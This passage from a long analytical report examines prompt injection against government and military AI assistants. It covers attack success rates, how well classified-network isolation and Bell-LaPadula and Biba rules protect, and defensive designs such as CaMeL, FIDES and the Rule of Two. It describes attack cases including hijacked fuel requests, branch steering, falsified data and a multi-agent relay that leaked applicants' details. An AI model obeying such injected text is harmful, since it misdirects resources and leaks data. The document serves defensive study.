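Detection can stop a series of attempts early. David C recommends logging tool calls and watching for failed ones, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Someone at the headquarters has to read the log, but if they notice the tenth odd request and block the sender, they prevent the other ninety attempts.

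Copies of one attack pose a further problem because they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a stranger sends the same email to 50 officers whose assistants use the same model, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of success. If the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one assistant obeyed, and in that case almost certainly only one would. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, there would be a 0.1% chance that all 50 obeyed. Both cases have an expected 0.05 failures, but 50 false fuel requests in one morning are a different sort of problem from one. The actual correlation is presumably somewhere in between, and a published success rate per attempt doesn't measure it.

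### How much a low rate justifies

Training does, however, make these attacks less likely to succeed. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate on July's adaptive coding test fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. In a separate test of agents using a web browser, it fell from 31.5% to 3.7% without extra safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison 2026), and The Decoder went further, titling its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. As recently as November 2025, Anthropic had described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem".

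The attack success rate on the coding test fell by more than 90%, which is real progress. It means that many attacks that used to work no longer do, and a casual attacker using a technique copied from someone else will usually fail. A difference like the one between 2.0% and 20.0% matters when choosing between two models.

Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of all the scenarios a browser agent will meet could be breakable, at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound assumes the 129 were a random sample, but people built them around attacks they already knew how to write. The September results for coding show how much a new attacker can change the outcome.

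More training data may not be enough to protect agents from prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one thousands of times, so developers should count the kinds of attack a model was trained on as well as the total. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

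Published rates also describe only the model and safeguards tested. An agency that runs the model without the vendor's probes, or with its own tools and instructions, has a different system and needs to test it. A closed network also changes who can get text to the model, but no system card measures the effect of that change.

Most importantly, a success rate doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack can do. Suppose the headquarters assistant receives 1,000 hostile messages a year and obeys 0.1% of them, an average of one a year. If the assistant can only summarise mail, the result is one misleading summary, which the headquarters might reasonably accept. If it can also submit fuel requests, and the supply software refuses anything over 9,000 litres without an officer's approval, the headquarters could lose at most 9,000 litres from that request. If nobody has set a limit, it could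 lose all the fuel in the depot. The model is equally resistant in all three cases, so an official who saw only the 0.1% figure couldn't tell them apart.

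## What isolating a classified network does and does not prevent

Prompt injection works only if an attacker can get text into the model's input. An official who runs a classified network could reasonably argue that strangers can't email anyone on it, so prompt injection is a problem for assistants on the open internet.

On a network with no connection to the internet, an outsider can't write to the officer's mailbox or put up a web page for the search tool to find. Stolen data also has no easy way out. EchoLeak needed an outside computer to receive what Copilot disclosed, and an assistant on an isolated network can't contact one. Everyone who logs in has a clearance, so the organisation knows who its users are and can punish those who misuse the system.

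Isolation probably also makes each attempt less likely to succeed, because somebody outside the network would know little about the assistant's tasks and would rarely learn whether an attempt had worked.

The objection doesn't apply to GenAI.mil or the military version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which run on the unclassified side, where there are guarded connections to the internet. A closed network is also much better at preventing data theft than at preventing wrong actions. If a false sentence in a report leads the headquarters assistant to request 90,000 litres of fuel, the harm happens without any data leaving the network.

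### Two sets of rules about reading and writing

Hostile text can still reach a model on an isolated network, because classified networks take in a great deal of outside material. The classic rules for protecting secrets permit this.

Those rules come from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research organisation. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to define "security" and "compromise" precisely enough to reason about them mathematically. In the form that textbooks now teach, their model has subjects, which are users and the programs acting for them, and objects, such as files. Each has a secrecy level, written here as λ:

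- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
- A subject *s* may write to an object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*).

The reading rule stops someone with a secret clearance from opening a top secret file. The writing rule is less obvious, because it also stops a user who is logged in at top secret from writing an unclassified memo. It exists because even a careful officer may run a program with hidden code that copies whatever it reads into a file anyone can open. The rule blocks that copy whatever the program does. An assistant that has followed instructions in a hostile email is much like that program, so the rule is good protection against theft through an assistant. However, Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that such rules don't cover covert channels, which are ways of signalling without writing to a file, for instance by slowing down a shared computer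 so that another program can time the delay.

Keeping a record secret does nothing to keep it accurate. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, took up that problem for the Air Force in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba's best-known policy, called strict integrity, gives each subject and object an integrity level ω, which stands for how far people can trust it. The directions are the reverse of Bell and LaPadula's:

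- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*).
- A subject *s* may write to an object *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*).

A trusted program therefore can't read untrusted material, which might corrupt it, and an untrusted program can't alter a trusted record. Commercial systems use such policies too. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of telephone companies, which want their billing system to monitor the switching system but not affect it.

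Suppose that the files on a secret network are also more trustworthy than a public web page. An assistant on that network would then face these limits:

| What the assistant tries to do | Bell and LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page copied onto the network | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Write to a public web page | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Read or write a secret file | Allowed | Allowed |

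The top row gives the main reply to the closed-network objection. Rules that protect secrets allow text to move from less classified networks to more classified ones, which is the direction a prompt injection aimed at a classified assistant travels.

An organisation can't solve this by applying both sets of rules to the same labels. As Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes on the two models, no information could then flow between levels, because the subject's level would have to be both at least and at most the object's, and therefore equal to it. Ray's solution is to label secrecy and integrity independently.

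Separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness are useful because secret material is often untrustworthy. An intercepted message from a foreign general may be top secret because its release would show how an agency collected it, but an adversary wrote it. A published army manual on fuel handling is unclassified and much safer for an assistant to rely on. A high classification is therefore no evidence that a text is free of hostile instructions.

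### Why analysts and planners need untrusted text

Biba's reading rule would make most intelligence work impossible. Analysts have to read what unreliable or hostile people write, including foreign newspapers, social media posts and captured documents. Planners need weather forecasts, shipping schedules and suppliers' delivery dates, which mostly come from unclassified systems. Refusing all of this material would protect a headquarters well against prompt injection but leave it with very little information about the enemy.

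Biba's report included a looser alternative, the ring policy, which lets subjects read anything and restricts only writing. This suits human analysts, who can read propaganda without obeying it, but it relies on their judgement. Some reliance on judgement is unavoidable because, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* explain, a subject can't leak a secret without reading it but can introduce bad information without having read any. A language model deserves less trust than an analyst because it may obey what it reads and can make up numbers even without an attacker.

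Biba's low-water-mark policy looks like a better fit for assistants. The subject may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. For example, the headquarters assistant could read a translated newspaper article, but would then lose the right to submit supply requests until it started again with an empty context. But so many staff tasks involve outside text that the assistant might be unable to submit anything for most of the day.

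### What a cross-domain solution checks

Outside material often reaches a classified network through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that passes selected data between networks of different classification. Some of these pass data in only one direction, and the hardware can enforce this, for example with an optical fibre that has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A one-way link into a secret network fits Bell and LaPadula's rules well, since text can enter from a less classified network without anything flowing back.

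NIST's catalogue of security controls has an entry on information flow, AC-4, and its optional additions describe the filtering in general terms. A transfer might go roughly like this:

1. The filter works out what type of file it has received and rejects any type that isn't on its list.
2. It checks the file's structure, such as its total size and the length of each field.
3. It takes the file apart and rebuilds a clean version from the contents, leaving out anything that could run as code.
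4. It searches the text for listed words, values outside a permitted range and hidden content. This step also helps to catch secrets on their way out.
5. It sends certain files to a person for review, then logs the result.

These checks are valuable against malicious software, which often depends on a file's structure. They are much weaker against prompt injection, where the harm lies in the meaning of an ordinary sentence. Suppose a supplier's report states that an exercise has moved and the fuel should go to a different depot. The file is plain text, and none of its words is on a list. The filter could not distinguish a true statement from an honest mistake or a lie, because the characters would be the same.

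Messages in rigid formats are easier to check than free text. A weather message with one field for wind speed and another for direction may carry a wrong number, but it has no room for an instruction. A headquarters could therefore let structured messages reach the assistant fairly freely and restrict what the assistant may do after reading free text.

A human reviewer can judge meaning but cannot keep up with a news feed, and may see nothing odd in a sentence that would mislead a model. A second language model could keep up, but the same sentence might mislead it too.

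Readers can also lose track of where text came from after it crosses into the network. If an assistant summarises a foreign blog and saves the summary in the document store, the next officer's search may return what looks like a secret staff paper. Applying Biba's rules later requires a record of the outside sources used in each document.

Isolation also delays repairs. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak centrally, but on a closed network somebody has to bring the new software across, test it and install it. An assistant there may well keep a known flaw, or an older model that is less resistant to attack, for longer than the commercial version does.

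### Insiders and shared assistants

Network isolation is not designed to stop people who are allowed to log in. A clearance makes it less likely that a user is hostile but does not rule this out. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from classified systems that she was cleared to use.

An assistant could help an insider find material faster. It also creates a new risk, because an insider can write a document that other people's assistants will read. The insider may have little access, but if a colleague's assistant follows instructions in the document, it acts with the colleague's permissions. If the document store keeps good records, the department can trace the author more easily than it could trace the sender of an anonymous email from outside.

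Compartments, which divide secret material among people with the same clearance, make a shared assistant especially hard to contain. Bell and LaPadula's rules can handle compartments if each label has two parts, a classification *l* and a set of compartments *C*. One label dominates another if

*l*₁ ≥ *l*₂ and *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂

One label dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its set of compartments includes every compartment in the other's. A subject may read an object if the subject's label dominates the object's, and may write to it if the object's label dominates the subject's.

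Two analysts with top secret clearances share an assistant. One analyst may see an invented compartment called Heron, and the other may see one called Larch. The assistant's service account can read both, so its label is top secret with the set {Heron, Larch}. Under the writing rule, the assistant may write only to objects whose labels include both compartments. Neither analyst may read such an object, so an assistant that followed the rules strictly couldn't answer either of them.

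The assistant would work only if someone exempted it from the writing rule and trusted it not to mix the compartments. Designers exempt some programs, such as one that releases documents after a review, but this is justified only if people can check the program thoroughly, and nobody can check a large language model that way. The possible damage also grows with each compartment the assistant serves. If it serves forty and its filter fails, material from any one could reach users of the other thirty-nine.

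The alternative is to give each session the label of the person using it. The Heron analyst's session starts with an empty context, and the search software returns only what that analyst may read. Separate sessions don't necessarily need separate copies of the model, because answering a question doesn't change its weights, the numbers that developers set during training. Further training changes the weights, so a model trained on Heron documents should carry the Heron label from then on.

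Saved chats, search indexes, logs and anything else the software keeps after a session ends must also stay separate. Logs are easy to overlook, but if they hold the full text of questions and answers from forty compartments, the administrator who reads them needs approval for all forty, or the organisation needs a separate log for each.

Governments have published little about how they separate model copies, document stores and logs. The War Department's May announcement about eight companies' technology refers to separate level 6 and level 7 environments but gives no details of these. A level 6 cloud is not allowed to hold anything above secret, so the higher level must have at least one separate installation, presumably with its own document store and logs. It is still unclear how one installation separates the compartments on its own network.

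Digital Today's *Mcloudoc builds N2SF based central document system for NST* gives a more concrete description, although it covers a South Korean document system rather than an AI assistant. The supplier built independent document stores for a business network with sensitive data and an internet network with open data. A controlled relay passes files between them, and no documents stay on users' own disks.

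### South Korea relaxes its separation rules

South Korea has required isolation well beyond classified networks and is now relaxing the requirement, partly so that organisations can use generative AI. Its financial firms have had to keep their internal networks off the internet since 2013, after a cyberattack paralysed several banks and broadcasters. Most generative AI services run in internet-based clouds, so the rule largely kept them out. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) offered exemptions to firms that first put enough security measures in place.

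In April 2026 the commission made it easier for exempted firms to change models, allowing simple, low-risk changes on written confirmation alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated*. This saves time, but models differ so much in their resistance to prompt injection that a seemingly simple change may need new tests.

By then the commission also had the opposite worry, that isolated firms could not use AI to defend themselves. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) let the 49 firms that were large enough apply to use advanced models and online security software for cyber defence only. Experts would screen the applicants, and each successful firm would get a one-year no-action letter, in effect a promise not to enforce the rule. In return, it would have to report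 what its tests found. The Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) widened eligibility to 75 firms in September and raised the number of places from 10 to 15. Firms had to draw up internal controls to replace separation, but the announcement gives no results from the first group, so it offers little evidence on whether such controls work as well as separation.

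The commission then decided to replace the rule itself. A task force will draft a phased plan by the first quarter of 2027 (Park, 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). On 1 December the commission said it would lift separation only for firms with advanced security (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*). It also plans a test programme for AI agents in financial services, with common standards for agents' identity, delegated authority and transaction records. Those standards matter more once a firm can no longer rely on the network boundary.

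Recent incidents don't settle whether this is wise. Between 30 September and 3 November, authorities received reports of 40 security incidents at 37 financial companies, which exposed more than 473,000 records. Separation was still the general rule, so it doesn't prevent every incident, but the count can't show how many others it stopped. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Park that separation had helped keep intrusions from spreading to critical systems. Hwang would vary the degree of separation with the importance of the system and its data.

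Government agencies are moving towards something similar. They had kept a uniform separation policy for 19 years, according to Son, a reporter for Digital Today. The National Intelligence Service's new framework, N2SF, instead sorts work data into confidential, sensitive and open grades, with different controls for each. In May 2026 the service deleted the clause in its guidelines that required internal networks to be separated from the internet, according to a security company's column, *'들어온 뒤'까지 검증한다, 접근 통제의 재설계* (윤, 2026).

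It is unclear how binding the framework is. The column describes grading as a duty, but Kang Bong-ho, an executive at the security company FasooAI, wrote in Digital Today that N2SF is not mandatory. *대규모 국가·공공 정보화 사업에 N2SF 적용한다* (방, 2026) reports that in September the intelligence service moved to apply N2SF to large public projects that had not followed it, so agencies may have less choice in practice than Kang suggests.

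Kang also expects more than 80% of the data at some agencies that serve the public to be open. Those agencies could move most of their material online without exposing secrets. But the three grades seem to rank data by how closely an agency must guard it, as Bell and LaPadula's levels do, rather than by how far an assistant can trust it. A member of the public could submit a form that is open-grade but contains a prompt injection, which would matter if an assistant with access to sensitive files read it.

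## Designs that keep authority outside the model

Neither training nor a closed network reliably keeps hostile text from influencing a model. Some designers therefore assume that an injection will sometimes work and arrange the surrounding software so that the attacker gains little from it, as OpenSSH's designers did with the process that handles strangers' traffic. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to ensure that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so their designs all give up some generality.

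### Two models with different privileges

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed building an assistant from two language models and an ordinary software controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads text from outside. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

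To summarise an email, the privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it. The controller stores the message under a name such as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model generates one, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and shows it to the user. An instruction hidden in the email could corrupt the summary, but the instruction never reaches the model that can use tools. As an exception, Willison allowed the privileged model to receive an answer from the quarantined model if ordinary software can check that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories.

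Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets raw text through would undo the protection. Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described another flaw, which Willison had not known about. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) recounts the paper's example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then sends the document to the wrong person, even though it follows the correct plan.

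### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. A task goes like this:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
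3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches two tags to each value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. It also tracks which values the program derived from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that looks at the tool, the inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

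In Bob's case, the address comes from notes that other people can edit. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the email, or the software could ask the user to approve it. Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access and are only information for the policy to check.

### A fuel request under CaMeL

The headquarters assistant's task of checking on fuel and requesting it if necessary shows which component holds which privilege when nobody is attacking.

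| Step | Component | What it works from | Privilege it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | Privileged model | The officer's sentence and the tool descriptions | None |
| Fetch the supply office's message | Interpreter | The plan | Read one mailbox |
| Find out whether a request is on record | Quarantined model | The message | None; it can answer only yes or no |
| Fetch the exercise plan | Interpreter | The plan | Search one collection |
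| Extract the quantity, place and date | Quarantined model | The exercise plan | None; it can only fill in three fields |
| Check the policy | Interpreter | The three values and their tags | None |
| File the request | Interpreter | The approved values | Submit one fuel request |

The policy might require all three values to come from the exercise plan and cap the quantity at 9,000 litres. If the quarantined model misreads the plan and returns 90,000, the interpreter refuses the call. The interpreter holds all three privileges and the models hold none. Preferably, it holds them through a delegated token that expires when the task ends.

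The models can still affect what the program does. The privileged model chooses which tools the program will call, so if it misunderstands the officer, it can write a bad plan that passes every check. A false message in the mailbox can also make the quarantined model answer "no" when the supply office already has a request. The program then takes the branch that orders fuel, and the headquarters gets a second load of 9,000 litres. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, meaning that hostile text can select one of the plan's existing paths but cannot add a new one.

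### FIDES and labels that travel with data

CaMeL's plan is complete before anyone opens a document. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible Microsoft design called FIDES, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing something of the previous results. Software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When it combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result keeps only the readers they share:

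readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

When two pieces of data are combined, the result counts as trusted only if both pieces do. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see it yet, has asked about the figures. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software will not send it to Marco on its own.

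The same method of combining labels would help with the analysts who share an assistant but have access to different compartments, Heron and Larch. An answer drawn only from Heron documents could go to anyone cleared for Heron, while an answer that draws on both compartments could go only to someone cleared for both. The headquarters would then rely on the labelling software, rather than the model, to keep the compartments separate.

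Labels alone would have the same drawback as Biba's low-water-mark policy, because one stranger's email would make everything the model did afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the planning model and giving it only their names, as in the two-model pattern. The planning model can query a quarantined model about the hidden text and limit the answer to a narrow format. A yes-or-no answer gives hostile text one bit of influence, which a policy can allow while blocking free-form sentences. The planning model can also open the hidden text, but then it loses access to any tool that doesn't allow untrusted input.

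### Simpler patterns and the rule of two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list six patterns. Two of them are Willison's pair of models and CaMeL's written program. The other four are easier to build:

| Pattern | How a headquarters might use it | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result | Nothing through the results; text pasted into the request can still pick an action from the list |
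| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any mail | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and answers yes or no, and software collects the answers | Get its own document wrongly included or left out |
| Context minimisation | Software turns the officer's request into a database query, then drops the request before the model writes the answer | Affect the query, but not the wording of the answer |

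The action selector is the strictest design and could already handle a good share of routine work, such as finding the right form. It can't summarise anything, because the model never reads the results of the actions it selects.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is looser and needs no special software. It draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" and lets an agent have any two of the following in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and a way to act or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as with a person's approval.

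The headquarters assistant, which combines all three, could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, or by drafting supply requests for the officer to submit. An official could apply the rule from a list of tools without reading code. But the rule is coarse, because it treats a supply tool with a limit of 9,000 litres the same as one that can empty the depot. Meta adds that a compliant design can still fail, for instance if the user confirms a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not replace least privilege.

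### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and others built the year before CaMeL, is the usual test for these designs. It pairs 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings (office work, banking, travel and the Slack messaging service) with planted attacks. The CaMeL paper describes a system that "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", in a passage Willison quotes. Later runs support that claim for blocking attacks but not for completing tasks.

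| Run | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 152 | 84% |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | Labels and policy checks on an ordinary agent | 0 | 42% |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | CaMeL | Not tested | 51% |

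The task figures for Costa and colleagues are plain averages over the four settings. An ordinary agent with labels completed half as many tasks as an undefended one, and FIDES recovered part of that loss by hiding untrusted text. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks.

The two CaMeL runs used different setups, so neither gives a definitive score. One comes from *SecureClaw*, which presents a rival design that completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison. The other comes from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the universities of Edinburgh and Oslo and Norway's defence research establishment. In both runs, CaMeL did not complete about half the tasks or more.

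CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. With half a million daily users, that increase would be a serious problem for a department whose AI chief already worries about capacity.

More capable models lose less performance under the restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. Applying CaMeL to each agent cut the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Even a 13.4-point drop is a large loss for an office that wants an assistant for everyday work.

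AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show much about defences on new models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for teams of agents, and none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. Since the attacks are fixed, a defence can also score well by recognising their wording. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one filter for GPT-4o-mini blocked all the fixed attacks but let through 28% of attacks that adapted to it. Designs that restrict an agent's actions held up better, as one would expect, since they don't depend on recognising the attack.

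Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that when they switched the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its completion rate fell sharply. An agency that installed the two models but postponed the policies would have much weaker protection than the published results suggest.

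### Products and official guidance

FIDES is the closest of these designs to ordinary use. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit, as an experimental feature (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). It also worked with GitHub, its code-hosting company, on an experimental version for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI. Users have to switch that version on, and it covers only some tools. Both products are for software developers and are separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that reads officers' mail. No government appears to have said publicly that it runs an assistant on FIDES or CaMeL.

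*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes a plan with branches before it sees the screen, and a quarantined model then describes what is on it. This could matter to governments because other software can connect to some of their older systems only through the screen.

The official guidance *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), written by the French cyber security agency ANSSI and its German equivalent, recommends limiting the access rights of language-model systems as needed, making their decisions transparent, and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. CaMeL fits the first two recommendations fairly well, since its interpreter can confine each call and an auditor can read the program that produced it. Whether it meets the third depends on which calls its policies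 send to a person.

### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL's central guarantee covers which tools an agent calls and in what order. Peters-Gill and colleagues define this guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent stays within a plan that only the user's instruction and other trusted information can shape. CaMeL's policies also limit the data that goes into each call. Neither protection ensures that the plan is sensible or that the data is true.

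The guarantee also fails if any of its assumptions do:

- The user's request has to be trustworthy. If an officer pastes in a paragraph from a hostile web page, the privileged model reads it as part of the request.
- The labels have to be right. In Microsoft's toolkit, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. Microsoft has asked developers whether to change this.
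- The interpreter has to be correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

Another limit of FIDES is that it controls the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If a secret message leads the assistant to request fuel, a supply clerk may guess something about the message. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would in effect bar the agent from any openly visible action once it had read a secret.

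The most practical gap appears when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The database contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator then copied it into its request to the messaging agent, which treated it as a trusted instruction and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

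The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving agents separate roles, such as a Reader and an Actuator, but this does little if the Reader's text reaches the Actuator as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this fault by sending instructions and data through separate channels and making the interpreter keep them apart. Averaged over five models, attacks on teams of agents in their tests succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. The tests used no policies, so the improvement came from protecting the plans.

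### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, was "deeply nervous" about asking that of ordinary users. At a headquarters, administrators would presumably maintain the policies, but they would need to know both the software and the work it is used for. To connect a new set of tools to Microsoft's experimental labelling software, someone has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels through it, and write or choose a policy.

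Some of these decisions are hard even for an expert. Microsoft and GitHub's labels mark files from public code repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. An administrator who copied this on a secret network by labelling everything internal as trusted would also be trusting captured documents, foreign news and whatever an insider had written. Similarly, in the fuel example, requiring the quantity to come from the exercise plan helps only if the headquarters controls who can edit the plan.

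An ordinary CaMeL policy also judges one call at a time, so it cannot easily express a rule about the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues address this in CaMeLoT by checking the whole program before it runs. For the headquarters assistant, a rule might be

**AG**(*submit a fuel request* ⇒ *approval requested*)

where **AG** means "at every point on every path through the plan". If any path breaks the rule, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo.

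Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team's assistant and, for each one, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap is unsurprising because they had picked rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT's check confirmed that the plan asked for approval before cutting a computer off from the network, but whether anyone gave that approval can be verified only while the system is running.

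Policies that are too strict also block legitimate work. In the AgentDojo run without attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked the same 17 of the 97 harmless tasks.

### Tasks that depend on what the documents say

Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that about a fifth require the agent to read something before anyone can know which tools it will need. The share is over 40% in banking and Slack. For the headquarters assistant, "deal with whatever is in my inbox" is such a task. A plan written in advance can cover the cases its author thought of, but an unexpected message may need a step that the plan doesn't include.

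According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the harmless tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the agent had committed to a plan too early. Committing early can also produce wrong actions. In several runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested equipment or dates returned data for something close, and the agent that had asked for it carried on with its plan. The headquarters assistant could do the same if the search tool returned last year's exercise plan. The policy would allow the request because the quantity would come from the right collection and fall below the limit, although an ordinary agent might have noticed the date.

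A privileged model can also write a plan so open-ended that a document's author controls what the agent does. Garby and colleagues saw this in two trials where the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program that read through the file and had a branch for every tool. The plan was fixed before the agent opened the file, but the file's author could still use any of the tools. The trials ran without policy checks, which would otherwise have applied to each call.

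Some of these failures are useful, because the designs tend to refuse the tasks on which an unprotected agent is most exposed to attack. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no action and leaves the choice to the text the agent reads. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked, for instance, asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and Costa and colleagues count those refusals as correct.

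As a compromise for the inbox, the quarantined model can sort each message into one of a few fixed categories, such as "fuel request", "meeting" or "leave for the officer", and the software runs a separate routine with its own policy for each. A hostile message could still cause the model to choose the wrong category, but not to create a new one. The officer would have to handle anything unusual, which may be a reasonable division of labour.

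### False data and misleading summaries

Hostile text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compares planted instructions with falsified data, which can cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong value. Against an undefended agent, falsified data succeeded in 49.1% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for planted instructions. CaMeL reduced the success rate of falsified data to 25.0% without its policies and 23.1% with them. The policies, at least as the researchers had set them up, therefore added little protection against these attacks.

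A summary can do harm even when no tool call goes wrong. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. At a headquarters, a false line in a foreign news report could lead the assistant to tell an officer that a bridge is open. The officer could then send a convoy to the bridge, even though the assistant only read a document and answered a question, both of which it is permitted to do.

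AgentDojo's results are a poor guide to this danger. When Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, they excluded those that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That exclusion is reasonable when testing whether an agent misuses its tools, but an attacker targeting an intelligence analyst may need only to alter the text the analyst reads.

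FIDES normally checks policies before tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, although Costa and colleagues say developers can extend the checks to answers. Blocking every answer that is based on untrusted text would stop an analyst from using the assistant on foreign news. Showing the source labels beside the answer would be more useful, because the officer could see that the claim about the bridge comes from one foreign website and check it before sending anyone.

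## Assistants that exceed their instructions without an attacker

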